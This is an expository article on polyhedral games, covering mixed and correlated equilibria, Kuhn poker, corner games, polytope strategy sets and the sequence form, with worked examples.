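# Polyhedral games, sequence-form strategies and the encoding length of a game

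## Games, mixed strategies and equilibria

Game theory studies decisions whose outcome depends on what several people choose. A game consists of players, the strategies available to each player, and a payoff to every player for each combination of strategies. In a polyhedral game, each player's strategies form a polytope (a bounded, flat-sided shape in some number of dimensions), and each player's payoff is linear in that player's own strategy. Polyhedral games include the payoff tables found in introductory textbooks and games played move by move on a tree, such as poker. Much of the research on these games concerns how long a computer needs to find an equilibrium, which depends on how one measures the size of a game.

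### Payoff tables and mixed strategies

The normal form, or strategic form, is the simplest description of a game. There are n players, and player i has a finite set of pure strategies. All players choose simultaneously, and their choices form a strategy profile s = (s₁, …, sₙ). A table lists each player's payoff uᵢ(s) at every profile. If each player has m strategies, the table has mⁿ cells with n payoffs in each.

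In *Game Theory Explorer*, Savani and von Stengel (2014) describe their software for solving games and work through a very small example. Player 1 picks row T or B, player 2 picks column l or r, and each cell holds player 1's payoff followed by player 2's.

| | l | r |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| **B** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

Players may also randomize. A mixed strategy for a player with m pure strategies is a vector x = (x₁, …, xₘ) of nonnegative numbers that add up to 1, where xₖ is the probability of playing the k-th pure strategy. These vectors form a simplex, which is a line segment for two pure strategies, a triangle for three and a tetrahedron for four. Its corners are the pure strategies.

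The standard theory assumes that players randomize independently and care only about their expected payoff, or expected utility. With two players, if aₖⱼ is player 1's payoff when row k meets column j, then player 1's expected utility under mixed strategies x and y is

u₁(x, y) = Σₖ Σⱼ xₖ aₖⱼ yⱼ.

With y fixed, this expression is linear in x. With more players, each term contains one probability per player, so the expression is multilinear, meaning that it is linear in each player's strategy when the other players' strategies are fixed. A mixed strategy therefore earns a weighted average of what its pure strategies earn. An average never exceeds its largest term, so a player always has a pure best reply.

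### Nash and correlated equilibrium

A Nash equilibrium is a profile x of mixed strategies from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. That is, uᵢ(x) ≥ uᵢ(t, x₋ᵢ) for every player i and every pure strategy t of that player, where x₋ᵢ stands for the strategies of everyone else. Checking pure deviations is enough because each player's expected payoff is linear in that player's own mixed strategy. In the table above, B gives player 1 a higher payoff than T in either column, and r is player 2's best reply to B, so (B, r) is the only Nash equilibrium, with a payoff of 4 for each player. John Nash proved in 1951 that every finite game has at least one equilibrium in mixed strategies.

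Robert Aumann introduced a second notion in 1974. In a correlated equilibrium a mediator draws a whole profile s from a distribution μ that all the players know, and then privately recommends to each player that player's part of it. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if obeying is a best reply to the obedience of the others. For every player i, every recommendation sᵢ and every alternative t, this means

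Σ μ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) · [uᵢ(t, s₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ)] ≤ 0,

with the sum running over everything the other players might have heard.

Two drivers meeting at a crossing illustrate the difference between correlated and Nash equilibria. Each can go or wait. A driver who waits gets 0, a driver who goes while the other waits gets 1, and if both go, each gets −10. A traffic light that gives one driver green and the other red by a fair coin toss is a correlated equilibrium. A driver who sees red knows the other will go, and a driver who sees green knows the other will wait, so neither gains by disobeying the light. Each driver's expected payoff is 1/2. Without the light, there are two Nash equilibria in which one driver goes and the other waits, and a symmetric one in which each goes with probability 1/11 and has an expected payoff of 0.

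Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, because a mediator can draw each player's strategy independently, so that players learn nothing about the others from their own recommendations. The traffic light example shows that the converse is false. Aumann's inequalities are linear in the unknowns μ(s), while Nash's condition contains products of different players' unknown probabilities. This accounts for most of the difference in computational difficulty between the two kinds of equilibrium when games are given as payoff tables.

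### Game trees and Kuhn poker

A payoff table doesn't show the order of moves, so the usual model for games played in turns is a game tree, also called the extensive form. Cheval, Horn and colleagues (2026), in *Computing Normal-Form Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games is in PPAD*, define it as a rooted tree in which each node where play continues belongs either to a player or to chance. The edges out of a player's node are that player's actions, the edges out of a chance node have fixed probabilities, and each terminal node has one payoff per player.

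A good running example is the game in Kuhn's *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* (1950), which he made simple enough to solve completely by hand. The deck has three cards, here a jack, a queen and a king in rising order. Both players pay an ante of 1 and receive one card each, and the third card stays face down. Player 1 then checks or bets 1. After a check, player 2 checks or bets 1, and if player 2 bets, player 1 folds or calls. After an opening bet, player 2 folds or calls. Nobody can raise. The betting can therefore take five courses.

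| Betting | Payoff to player 1 |
|---|---|
| check, check | 1 to the holder of the higher card |
| check, bet, fold | −1 |
| check, bet, call | 2 to the holder of the higher card |
| bet, fold | +1 |
| bet, call | 2 to the holder of the higher card |

The game is zero-sum because whatever one player wins, the other loses. Chance moves first and picks one of six deals, each with probability 1/6. Each deal allows five courses of betting, so there are 30 terminal positions. Each deal also has four decision nodes, two per player. Together with the initial chance node, the tree has 1 + 24 + 30 = 55 nodes.

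Player 1, holding the queen, cannot tell whether player 2 has the jack or the king. The tree contains a separate node for each case, and player 1 has to act the same way at both. An information set is a set of nodes that the player to move cannot tell apart, and the same actions must be available at all of them. In Kuhn poker, player 1 has six information sets, one for each card at the opening and one for each card after player 1 checks and player 2 bets. Player 2 also has six, one for each card after player 1 checks and one for each card after player 1 bets. Each of the twelve information sets contains two nodes and has two available actions.

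What players can observe may change the outcome of a game. In the tree form of the two-by-two game above, player 1 moves first and player 2 chooses l or r at a single information set with two nodes. Savani and von Stengel also analyse the version in which player 2 sees the first move. Player 2 then has two information sets and can plan to answer T with l and B with r. Against that plan, T gives player 1 a payoff of 5 and B gives only 4, so T becomes part of an equilibrium, even though no rational player would choose it in the simultaneous game.

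A game has perfect recall if players never forget what they knew or did earlier. Formally, each node has a list of the information sets that the player to move there has already passed through, with the action chosen at each. The game has perfect recall if all nodes in the same information set have the same list. Kuhn poker has perfect recall, but it would not if player 1 forgot the card between the opening check and the reply to a bet. Three of the information sets would then merge into one, and the nodes inside it would have different lists.

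A pure plan, or pure strategy of the tree, fixes one action at every information set of a player, including those that the plan's own earlier actions make unreachable. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over pure plans: the player draws a complete plan before the game starts and follows it. A behaviour strategy has a separate distribution over actions at each information set, and the player draws an action on reaching that set. In Kuhn poker, a behaviour strategy for player 1 takes six numbers, one per information set, while a mixed strategy takes 63, because the probabilities of the 64 pure plans must add up to 1.

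Kuhn proved in 1953 that, with perfect recall, every mixed strategy has a behaviour strategy that leads to each terminal node with the same probability, whatever the other players do, so players can use behaviour strategies, which have a shorter description, without loss.

### Polytopes, linear programs and hard problems

A polytope can be described as a bounded set of points that satisfy finitely many linear inequalities, or as the convex hull of finitely many points, which is the set of all their weighted averages. The smallest set of points with this convex hull consists of the polytope's vertices. Both descriptions are short for a simplex, but their lengths can differ greatly for other polytopes. A cube in d dimensions needs only 2d inequalities, 0 ≤ xₖ ≤ 1 for each coordinate, but it has 2ᵈ vertices. For d = 30, that is 60 inequalities and more than a billion vertices.

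A linear program is the problem of maximizing or minimizing a linear function subject to linear inequalities. If the allowed points form a nonempty polytope, some vertex is optimal. Algorithms do not have to check the vertices one by one, which would be impractical for a polytope with as many vertices as a 30-dimensional cube but a less simple shape.

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps is at most a constant times a fixed power of the input length n. For n = 100, n³ is a million, while 2ⁿ has 31 digits. Leonid Khachiyan showed in 1979 that linear programs can be solved in polynomial time, with a step count that grows with the number of digits in the data as well as the number of variables and inequalities. Whether the dependence on digits could be avoided remained open until November 2026, when OpenAI published a strongly polynomial algorithm, whose number of arithmetic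 operations depends only on the numbers of variables and inequalities. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, counts this question as one of the two big open problems in optimization. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*, reports that the algorithm was part of a batch of OpenAI results with machine-checked proofs. An internal AI model produced the preprint mentioned in that title.

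The class P consists of the yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. NP consists of those for which an algorithm can check a proposed proof of "yes" in polynomial time, as one checks a filled-in Sudoku. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time algorithm, but the question was still open when Basu and Sabin (2026) wrote about it on November 28 in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*. One NP-hard problem in game theory is deciding whether a two-player payoff table has more than one Nash equilibrium.

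Finding a single Nash equilibrium is a different kind of problem, because Nash proved that one always exists. Christos Papadimitriou defined the class PPAD in 1994 for search problems in which a solution is guaranteed to exist and the difficulty is in finding it. The model problem is a network of one-way links in which every point has at most one link in and at most one link out. The task is to start from a point with a link out and none in, and find another point with exactly one link. A short program computes the neighbours of any given point, so the network can have exponentially many points. The path from the starting point must end somewhere, but following it may take exponentially long.

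The class PPAD includes the problems of finding approximate fixed points of continuous functions and Nash equilibria of two-player games given as payoff tables. Finding these equilibria is also PPAD-hard, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in the class. Nobody knows such an algorithm.

Correlated equilibria of a payoff table are much easier to compute than Nash equilibria. Aumann's inequalities are linear in μ, so together with μ(s) ≥ 0 and the requirement that the probabilities add up to 1, they form a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time. Computing a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard even with two players. This is the usual textbook contrast for games given as a table, and *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) restates it.

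### The table and the tree

Any game tree can be turned into a payoff table. The rows are player 1's pure plans, the columns are player 2's, and each cell holds the expected payoffs when the players use those plans. In Kuhn poker, suppose player 1 opens with a bet only when holding the king and, after checking, calls a bet with the queen but folds the jack. Suppose player 2 bets or calls with the king and otherwise checks or folds. Over the six deals, player 1 gets −1, −1, +1, −2, +1 and +1, for a total of −1, so the entry for player 1 is −1/6.

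Each player has six information sets with two actions each, which give 2⁶ = 64 pure plans. The table therefore has 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries, one for each pair of plans, while the tree has only 30 terminal positions. Kuhn counted only 27 plans for player 1 because he left out instructions that could never matter. A player who opens with a bet has no second decision, which leaves three options per card instead of four. Leaving out these instructions makes the table smaller, but *Efficient evolutionary dynamics with extensive-form games* (2013) notes that *reduced* tables are still exponential in the size of the tree.

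The growth is easy to see when the same game is played with 13 cards of different rank. It has 156 deals and 780 terminal positions, and the whole tree has 1,405 nodes, which a computer can store easily. Each player has 26 information sets and therefore 2²⁶ pure plans, about 67 million, so the table has 2⁵² cells, roughly 4.5 quadrillion. Even with Kuhn's trimming, player 1 has 3¹³ plans, about 1.6 million. Each further card adds a few dozen or a few hundred nodes to the tree and multiplies the number of cells by 16.

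The linear program for correlated equilibrium has one unknown per cell of the payoff table. For Kuhn poker, it has 4,096 unknowns and 2 × 64 × 63 = 8,064 incentive inequalities, which is routine to solve. For the 13-card game, the program is too large to write down. Its running time is polynomial in the size of the table but exponential in the size of the tree. Anagnostides and colleagues point out that the standard methods for computing correlated equilibria depend on each player having a number of pure strategies that is polynomial in the length of the game's description. Game trees routinely violate this condition.

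The phrase "polynomial in the size of the game" is ambiguous until size is defined. Complexity theorists define it as the game's encoding length, which is the number of bits used to write the game in a specified format. Game trees with perfect recall can also be written in the sequence form, which avoids listing the plans and is about as large as the tree itself.

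## What a polyhedral game is

*Polynomial-Time Computation of Exact Φ-Equilibria in Polyhedral Games* (Farina and Pipis, 2024) defines a polyhedral game as an n-player game in which each player p has a strategy set Aₚ, which is a polytope in dₚ dimensions, and a multilinear utility function uₚ. The function uₚ gives a real number for every choice of strategies x₁ in A₁, x₂ in A₂ and so on up to xₙ in Aₙ, and it is linear in each player's strategy, not only player p's.

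Farina and Pipis take this definition from *No-Regret Learning in Convex Games* (Gordon, Greenwald and Marks, 2008), which studies players that learn by playing the same game repeatedly. They add the requirement that the inequalities describing each polytope have rational coefficients, because their algorithms compute exact answers.

Linearity in player p's own strategy means that the utility can be written as

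uₚ(x₁, …, xₙ) = xₚ · gₚ(x₋ₚ),

where gₚ(x₋ₚ) is a vector with dₚ entries that depends only on the other players' strategies, and the dot stands for the inner product (multiply matching entries and add the results). The vector is the gradient of uₚ with respect to xₚ. Its k-th entry is the amount that player p gains per unit of the k-th coordinate. However many opponents there are and however complicated their strategies, player p needs only these dₚ numbers to choose a best reply. Finding one is a linear program over the polytope Aₚ.

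### A payoff table in this format

In the two-by-two game of the previous section, let x₁ and x₂ be the probabilities with which player 1 chooses T and B, and y₁ and y₂ those with which player 2 chooses l and r. Both strategy polytopes are line segments. Player 1's expected payoff is

u₁(x, y) = 5x₁y₁ + 3x₁y₂ + 6x₂y₁ + 4x₂y₂ = x₁(5y₁ + 3y₂) + x₂(6y₁ + 4y₂).

The gradient for player 1 is therefore (5y₁ + 3y₂, 6y₁ + 4y₂), and its two entries are the expected payoffs of T and B. If player 2 picks l with probability 1/4, the gradient is (3.5, 4.5). The second entry exceeds the first by y₁ + y₂ = 1, so the best reply is always the vertex (0, 1), which is B.

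Player 2's payoff is y₁(2x₁ + 3x₂) + y₂(x₁ + 4x₂). Player 2's gradient against B is (3, 4), so r is the best reply, and (B, r) is again the only Nash equilibrium. If player 1 instead tossed a fair coin between T and B, player 2's gradient would be (2.5, 2.5), and every point of player 2's segment would be a best reply.

For n players, a payoff tensor replaces the table. It is an array of numbers with one index per player. Each number is multiplied by the n probabilities that belong to its indices, and the expected payoff is the sum of these products. This formula is also defined for vectors that are not probability distributions. *Multilinear Games* (Chan, Jiang and colleagues, 2016) uses it for games in which each player's strategy vector ranges over some other polytope, and each player's index has one value per coordinate of that player's vector.

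### The corner game

Here is a small game whose strategy sets are not simplices. Two ice-cream sellers share a beach and decide separately, before the weekend, on which days to open. On each day, a seller who opens alone earns 3, a seller who opens alongside the other loses 1, and a seller who stays shut gets 0. Let x₁ and x₂ be the probabilities that the first seller opens on Saturday and on Sunday, and y₁ and y₂ those of the second seller. Each strategy set is a square, with 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1, and the first seller's payoff is

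u₁(x, y) = x₁(3 − 4y₁) + x₂(3 − 4y₂).

Because of the constant 3, this function is affine in y, meaning linear plus a constant. *The Complexity of Proper Equilibrium in Extensive-Form and Polytope Games* (Zhang, Anagnostides et al., 2026) allows affine utilities in its definition. The difference from linear utilities is harmless, because we can give each strategy an extra coordinate that always equals 1. With y₀ = 1, the factor 3 − 4y₁ becomes 3y₀ − 4y₁, which is linear.

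The square has four vertices: stay shut, open on Saturday only, open on Sunday only, and open on both days. Marks (2008), in *No-Regret Learning and Game-Theoretic Equilibria*, a doctoral dissertation at Brown University, defines the corner game of a polyhedral game by keeping the players and the payoffs but allowing only vertices as strategies. A polytope has finitely many vertices, so the corner game is an ordinary payoff table. These are the first seller's payoffs in it, with the first seller choosing the row:

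| | Shut | Saturday | Sunday | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Shut** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Saturday** | 3 | −1 | 3 | −1 |
| **Sunday** | 3 | 3 | −1 | −1 |
| **Both** | 6 | 2 | 2 | −2 |

In the corner game, a seller can reach any point of the square other than a corner only on average, by randomizing over the corners, and usually more than one mix gives the same point. The centre (1/2, 1/2) is the mean of an even mix of "shut" and "both", and also of an even mix of "Saturday" and "Sunday". Gordon and colleagues needed a rule that picks one mix for each point, so they cut the polytope into simplices. They cut the square along the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The point (1/3, 2/3) then lies in the triangle with corners (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the only mix of these corners with that mean puts weight 1/3 on each.

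### Replacing a mixture by its mean

Against a rival who opens on Saturday only, the mix of "shut" and "both" earns (0 + 2)/2 = 1, and the mix of "Saturday" and "Sunday" earns (−1 + 3)/2 = 1. The two mixes also earn the same in every other column. More generally, if the players of a polyhedral game randomize independently, expected payoffs depend only on the mean of each player's mixture.

To prove it for three players, let σ₁(s), σ₂(t) and σ₃(r) be the probabilities with which the players choose their vertices s, t and r, and let m₁ = Σ σ₁(s)·s be the mean of player 1's mixture, with m₂ and m₃ defined in the same way. Let u be any player's utility. Independence means that the probability of a triple of vertices is the product of the three probabilities, so the expected payoff is

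Σₛ Σₜ Σᵣ σ₁(s) σ₂(t) σ₃(r) u(s, t, r).

1. Fix s and t and carry out the sum over r. Since u is linear in player 3's strategy, the weighted average of the payoffs is the payoff at the weighted average: Σᵣ σ₃(r) u(s, t, r) = u(s, t, m₃).
2. Fix s and carry out the sum over t. Linearity in player 2's strategy gives Σₜ σ₂(t) u(s, t, m₃) = u(s, m₂, m₃).
3. Carry out the sum over s. Linearity in player 1's strategy gives Σₛ σ₁(s) u(s, m₂, m₃) = u(m₁, m₂, m₃).

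With n players there are n such steps. Affine utilities also work, because the probabilities sum to 1 and so leave the constant term unchanged.

The proof uses the fact that each player's payoff is linear in every player's strategy, and linearity in the player's own strategy would not be enough. Suppose player 1 chooses x and player 2 chooses y, both between 0 and 1, and player 1's payoff is xy², which is linear in x but not in y. If player 2 chooses 0 or 1 with equal probability, player 1's expected payoff is x/2, but if player 2 plays the mean, 1/2, the payoff is x/4.

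The Nash equilibria of the two games correspond. If a profile of mixtures is an equilibrium of the corner game, then the profile of its means is an equilibrium of the polyhedral game. Any point z of Aₚ is a weighted average of vertices, so by deviating to z, player p gets the same weighted average of the payoffs from those vertices. No vertex gives p more than the equilibrium payoff, so z doesn't either. Conversely, any mixtures whose means form an equilibrium of the polyhedral game are an equilibrium of the corner game. A vertex gives p the same payoff against the other players' mixtures as against their means, so no vertex is a profitable deviation. The corner game is finite, so it has a Nash equilibrium by Nash's theorem, and therefore every polyhedral game has one too.

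The correspondence is many-to-one. In the sellers' game, each seller opening with probability 3/4 on each day is an equilibrium, because 3 − 4 · 3/4 = 0 and opening then earns as much as staying shut. A seller can do this by opening on both days with probability 3/4 and on neither with probability 1/4, or by opening on both days with probability 1/2, and on only Saturday or only Sunday with probability 1/4 each. The corner game has infinitely many such equilibria, all with the same means.

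Before 2016, researchers had used the replacement separately for several kinds of games, including game trees and security games. Chan and colleagues identified multilinearity as the property that makes it work in all of them. The replacement saves space because a point of the polytope takes only dₚ numbers, while a mixture may need one probability for each of exponentially many vertices.

### What the mean leaves out

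The proof fails if the players' choices are correlated. Suppose a mediator tosses a fair coin to decide which seller opens on Saturday only and which on Sunday only. They never meet, and each earns 3. If the coin instead decides which single day both of them open, they always meet, and each loses 1. In both arrangements, each seller is equally likely to open on Saturday only or Sunday only, so each seller's mean is (1/2, 1/2). If the sellers tossed separate coins, each would earn 1 in expectation, which is the value of u₁ at those means.

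The first arrangement is a correlated equilibrium, since a seller told to open on Saturday knows that the other will open on Sunday and cannot do better by switching. The second is not, since a seller told to open on Saturday would rather switch to Sunday. Both arrangements have the same means, so the means alone do not determine whether a joint distribution is a correlated equilibrium.

Marks proved that the corner game still captures the payoffs of all correlated equilibria. A mediator in the polyhedral game may recommend any point of a polytope, including interior ones. Marks converts this mediator into one that recommends only vertices. Whenever the original mediator would recommend a point a to a player, the new one draws a vertex at random from a distribution with mean a, independently for each player. By the argument above, this leaves the expected payoffs unchanged for each combination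 of original recommendations, and it preserves the correlation between the players' recommendations.

No player gains by disobeying the new mediator. If some rule for replacing recommended vertices were profitable, the player could have used it against the original mediator. When recommended a, the player would apply the rule to each vertex in the mix for a and play the average of the results. By linearity, this deviation would earn just as much, which contradicts the assumption that the original recommendations were an equilibrium. Conversely, every correlated equilibrium of the corner game is also one of the polyhedral game, because if no vertex is a better choice after a given recommendation, then no average of vertices is better.

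The mean also doesn't show which of a player's own choices occur together. The rule "if you were going to open on both days, stay shut instead" changes an even mix of "shut" and "both" but not an even mix of "Saturday" and "Sunday". The two mixes have the same mean, so the rule's effect is not a function of the mean. Swap regret measures how much a learner would have gained by systematically swapping some past choices for others, and *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2025) lists at least five competing definitions of it for these games. Φ-equilibria, which let players deviate only by rules in a chosen set Φ, therefore depend heavily on the choice of Φ.

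Proper equilibrium, which Roger Myerson introduced in 1978, is also defined in terms of individual vertices. It is a Nash equilibrium that survives when players make occasional mistakes, and make mistakes that lose more payoff far less often than those that lose less. Applying the definition requires ranking pure strategies by payoff and comparing their probabilities. Zhang and colleagues count a point of the polytope as a proper equilibrium if it is the mean of some proper equilibrium of the corner game. They proved that finding one is NP-hard when explicit inequalities describe the polytopes, even with two players who have identical payoffs. But in game trees, they found it no harder than computing a Nash equilibrium.

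### Few inequalities, many vertices

Many games without a game tree have strategy polytopes with a short description and an enormous number of vertices. Route choice is a standard example. Suppose a city is 20 blocks long and 20 blocks wide, every street is one-way, north or east, and drivers travel from the south-west corner to the north-east corner. The city has 441 junctions, 840 street segments and about 138 billion routes. A driver's strategy has one coordinate per segment, the probability of using it. The constraints are that no coordinate is negative, that one unit of flow leaves the starting corner and arrives at the destination, and that inflow equals outflow at every other junction. The vertices of this polytope are exactly the routes, written as vectors of zeros and ones.

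The delay on a segment can be any function of the number of drivers using it. If the drivers randomize independently, the probability that exactly k of the others use a given segment is affine in each driver's strategy, so expected delays are affine too. One can compute these probabilities by adding the drivers one at a time, without listing routes. A coordinate of 1/2 means that a driver uses the segment with probability 1/2, not that half a car uses it, and the payoff is the expected delay.

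In a Bayesian game, each player has private information, called a type, and a pure strategy picks an action for every possible type. In a sealed-bid auction with 10 possible valuations and 20 possible bids, a bidder has 20¹⁰ pure strategies, about 10 trillion. A point in the bidder's polytope gives one probability distribution over bids for each valuation, so the polytope is a product of 10 simplices, with 200 coordinates, 200 inequalities and 10 equations. Expected payoffs are multilinear because each combination of types and bids contributes its payoff times the probability of those types times one bid probability per player.

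Chan and colleagues also mention guards who can protect only k of m targets. The polytope consists of the vectors whose m coordinates lie between 0 and 1 and add up to k, and its vertices correspond to the possible sets of protected targets. With 50 targets and 10 guards, there are 100 inequalities, one equation and more than 10 billion vertices.

Colonel Blotto, which Farina and Pipis mention as a game with exponentially large strategy sets, needs more care. Two commanders each divide a fixed number of troops among several battlefields, and the larger force wins each battlefield. The payoff is not linear in the number of troops, because one extra soldier may or may not change who wins. A natural remedy is a coordinate for each pair of a battlefield and a troop number, giving the probability of sending that many troops there. These coordinates need more constraints than that the probabilities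 for each battlefield add up to 1 and that the average total is right. With two troops and two battlefields, those two conditions allow a commander to send 0 or 2 troops to the first battlefield with equal probability and always 1 to the second. The total is then always 1 or 3, although it averages 2.

Treating each division of the troops as a route through a network solves the problem. The commander goes through the battlefields in order, and each junction records how many troops are already committed. Sending t troops to the next battlefield corresponds to taking the road to the junction with t more troops committed. With 100 troops and 10 battlefields, there are about 4.3 trillion ways to divide the troops, but the network has only 41,410 roads. The probability of sending t troops to a given battlefield is a sum of road coordinates, and the expected number of battlefields won is linear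 in each commander's probabilities.

As Blotto illustrates, a polyhedral game's inequalities must describe exactly the convex hull of the pure strategies. Network-flow constraints do this automatically, but for other sets the convex hull may need exponentially many inequalities. Chan and colleagues point out that without the exactness requirement, multilinear games could express NP-hard problems with only one decision-maker, such as choosing the most valuable items that fit in a knapsack.

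### Older and neighbouring definitions

The term is much older than the definition above. Philip Wolfe published "Determinateness of polyhedral games" in 1956 in *Linear inequalities and related systems*, a volume edited by Harold Kuhn and Albert Tucker. In a review of the volume, Motzkin (1957) described Wolfe's subject as matrix games with "polyhedral, instead of simplicial, strategy sets". These games have two players with opposed interests, so Wolfe's class is narrower than the modern one, which allows any number of players and any multilinear payoffs. The meaning of "polyhedral" has also shifted. A polyhedron can be unbounded, but Farina and Pipis note that the strategy sets of polyhedral games are bounded.

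Gordon and colleagues used the term "convex game" for a game in which each strategy set is a closed, bounded and convex subset of Euclidean space and payoffs are multilinear. A strategy set can therefore be a disc, which has infinitely many corners. Marks used the name "polyhedral game" for convex games whose strategy sets have finitely many corners. Recent papers often call these polytope games. *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games* (Anagnostides, Balcan and colleagues, 2026) gives route choice and game trees as the main examples.

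In *Polytope-form games and Index/Degree Theories for Extensive-Form Games*, Pahl (2022) calls games with polytope strategy sets and affine payoffs "polytope-form games", and reports that an earlier work called them "strategic-form games". Pahl starts from a payoff table and merges equivalent mixed strategies, which reduces the simplex to a polytope. He studies the index, a whole number assigned to each connected set of equilibria that measures whether they survive small changes in the payoffs. Merging equivalent strategies doesn't change the index, so the smaller description keeps this information about robustness.

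The multilinear games of Chan and colleagues differ slightly. Their pure strategies are all the points with whole-number coordinates in a polytope whose vertices also have whole-number coordinates. In the interval from 0 to 2, for instance, 1 is a pure strategy although it is not a vertex. The extra strategies change little, because by linearity each gives the same payoff as some mixture of vertices.

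In *Polytope Games* (2000), Bhattacharjee, Thuijsman and Vrieze study a different kind of game under a familiar name. A single polytope restricts the two players' strategies jointly, so what one player may do depends on what the other does. Their example is two neighbouring countries with a limit on their combined pollution. They observe that if each player has a separate polytope, the game is equivalent to a payoff table whose pure strategies are the extreme points. This is the corner game, which Marks named eight years later. A joint restriction rules out this reduction because it forbids some pairs of strategies that are individually possible.

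Concave games are a broader class than polyhedral games. Their strategy sets are convex, and each player's payoff is a concave, not necessarily linear, function of that player's own strategy. Playing the average of several strategies can therefore yield more than randomizing among them. For example, if a player picks a number x between 0 and 1 and receives −(x − 1/2)², tossing a coin between the vertices 0 and 1 yields −1/4, while playing their mean yields 0. The corner game of a concave game can thus omit strategies that yield more than any mix of vertices, and a proof that some kind of equilibrium is hard to compute in concave games does not automatically apply to polyhedral games.

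## How the sequence form turns a game tree into a polytope

To treat a game tree as a polyhedral game, we have to describe each player's strategies as points of a polytope on which payoffs are linear. Mixed strategies meet this condition, but each needs a coordinate for every pure plan, or 64 coordinates in Kuhn poker and about 67 million in the 13-card version.

Behaviour strategies are much shorter, and in Kuhn poker either player's behaviour strategies fill a six-dimensional cube. But payoffs are not linear on this cube, because the probabilities of successive actions multiply. Suppose player 1 holds the queen and player 2 the jack, and player 2 bets after every check and folds to every bet. Let b be the probability that player 1 opens with a bet, and c the probability that player 1, after checking, calls player 2's bet. Betting wins 1, checking and calling wins 2, and checking and folding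 loses 1, so player 1's expected payoff is

b + (1 − b)(2c − (1 − c)) = 2b + 3c − 3bc − 1.

Averaging two behaviour strategies is not the same as randomizing between them, because of the product bc. A player who plans to check and then call (b = 0, c = 1) earns 2. A player who bets, but would have folded after a check (b = 1, c = 0), earns 1. Tossing a coin to choose between the two plans earns 1.5, but playing the point halfway between them in the cube, b = c = 1/2, earns only 0.75.

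Von Stengel's *Extensive Games and the Sequence Form* replaces each product of behaviour probabilities along a player's own path with a single new variable. These variables satisfy linear equations, and payoffs are linear in them.

### One variable per sequence

A sequence is the list of a player's own actions on the way to some position in the tree, leaving out moves by chance and the other players. Actions at different information sets count as different even if they have the same name, so betting with the queen and betting with the king are two sequences. Farina, Bianchi and Sandholm (2019), in *Coarse Correlation in Extensive-Form Games*, define a sequence as a pair (I, a) of an information set and an action available there, and add an empty sequence, ∅, for a player who has not yet moved. The pair identifies the whole list because, under perfect recall, the player's earlier actions are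 the same at every node in I.

In Kuhn poker, player 1 has four sequences besides the empty sequence ∅ when holding the queen: bet, check, check–fold and check–call. The jack and the king add four each, for a total of 13 including ∅. In general, a player has one sequence for every action at every information set, plus ∅.

A sequence-form strategy x gives each sequence σ a number x(σ), the probability that the player makes all the moves in σ when chance and the other players allow it. If player 1 always bets with the queen, then x(bet) = 1, although player 1 receives the queen in only a third of all deals. The coordinates of x are therefore not a probability distribution over sequences, and they usually add up to more than 1. Many papers call x a realization plan.

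Three conditions follow from this meaning:

1. The player always makes all the moves in an empty list, so x(∅) = 1.
2. At each information set I, the player takes exactly one action. If σ_I is the sequence that leads to I, then the numbers x(σ_I a), added over all actions a at I, equal x(σ_I).
3. No coordinate is negative.

The second condition works like the traffic equations in the route-choice game, except that what splits is the probability of arriving at an information set. For player 1 with the queen, the equations are

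x(∅) = 1,

x(bet) + x(check) = x(∅),

x(check–fold) + x(check–call) = x(check).

With everything except the constants on the left-hand side, they take the form Fx = f, where F is this matrix and f is its last column:

| | ∅ | bet | check | check–fold | check–call | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Root** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Opening** | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Reply to a bet** | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

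The jack and the king each add two rows and four columns of the same kind. Player 1's full matrix has 7 rows and 13 columns, and 19 of its 91 entries are nonzero. In every game with perfect recall, the entries of F are 0, 1 or −1, and each column has a single 1. The set of all x with Fx = f and x ≥ 0 is the player's sequence-form polytope. In Kuhn poker, the seven equations are independent, so the polytope has dimension 13 − 7 = 6.

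Player 2 moves at most once per hand, so ∅ leads to all six of player 2's information sets. If y is player 2's strategy, the equations for the queen are

y(check after a check) + y(bet after a check) = y(∅),

y(fold after a bet) + y(call after a bet) = y(∅).

Player 2 also has 13 sequences and 7 equations, and the polytope again has dimension 6.

### Conversion to behaviour strategies and Kuhn's theorem

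The sequence-form strategy for a behaviour strategy assigns each sequence the product of the probabilities of its actions. If player 1, holding the queen, bets with probability 1/4 and, after checking, calls a bet with probability 2/3, then x(bet) = 1/4, x(check) = 3/4, x(check–call) = 3/4 · 2/3 = 1/2 and x(check–fold) = 1/4.

In the other direction, the probability of action a at information set I is x(σ_I a) / x(σ_I), which in the example gives (1/2) / (3/4) = 2/3 for the call. If x(σ_I) = 0, the player's own earlier choices rule out reaching I, so any probabilities will do there. *Baseball, An Extensive-Form Game-Theoretic Duel* (Ferrando and Kohn, 2026) gives the proof that this conversion works. The flow equation at I makes the fractions add up to 1. Along a sequence σ, each denominator cancels the numerator before it, so the product of the fractions is x(σ) again.

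A mixed strategy also has a sequence-form strategy, in which x(σ) is the total probability of the plans that make every move in σ. These values satisfy the flow equations because each plan that leads to I picks exactly one action there. For the coin toss between "check, then call" and "bet", x(bet) = x(check) = x(check–call) = 1/2 and x(check–fold) = 0. Division then gives b = 1/2 and c = 1. With these values, the formula for player 1's payoff gives 1.5, the same as the coin toss. The halfway point of the cube had the wrong value of c because it averaged in the fold instruction from the plan that bets, which never faces that decision.

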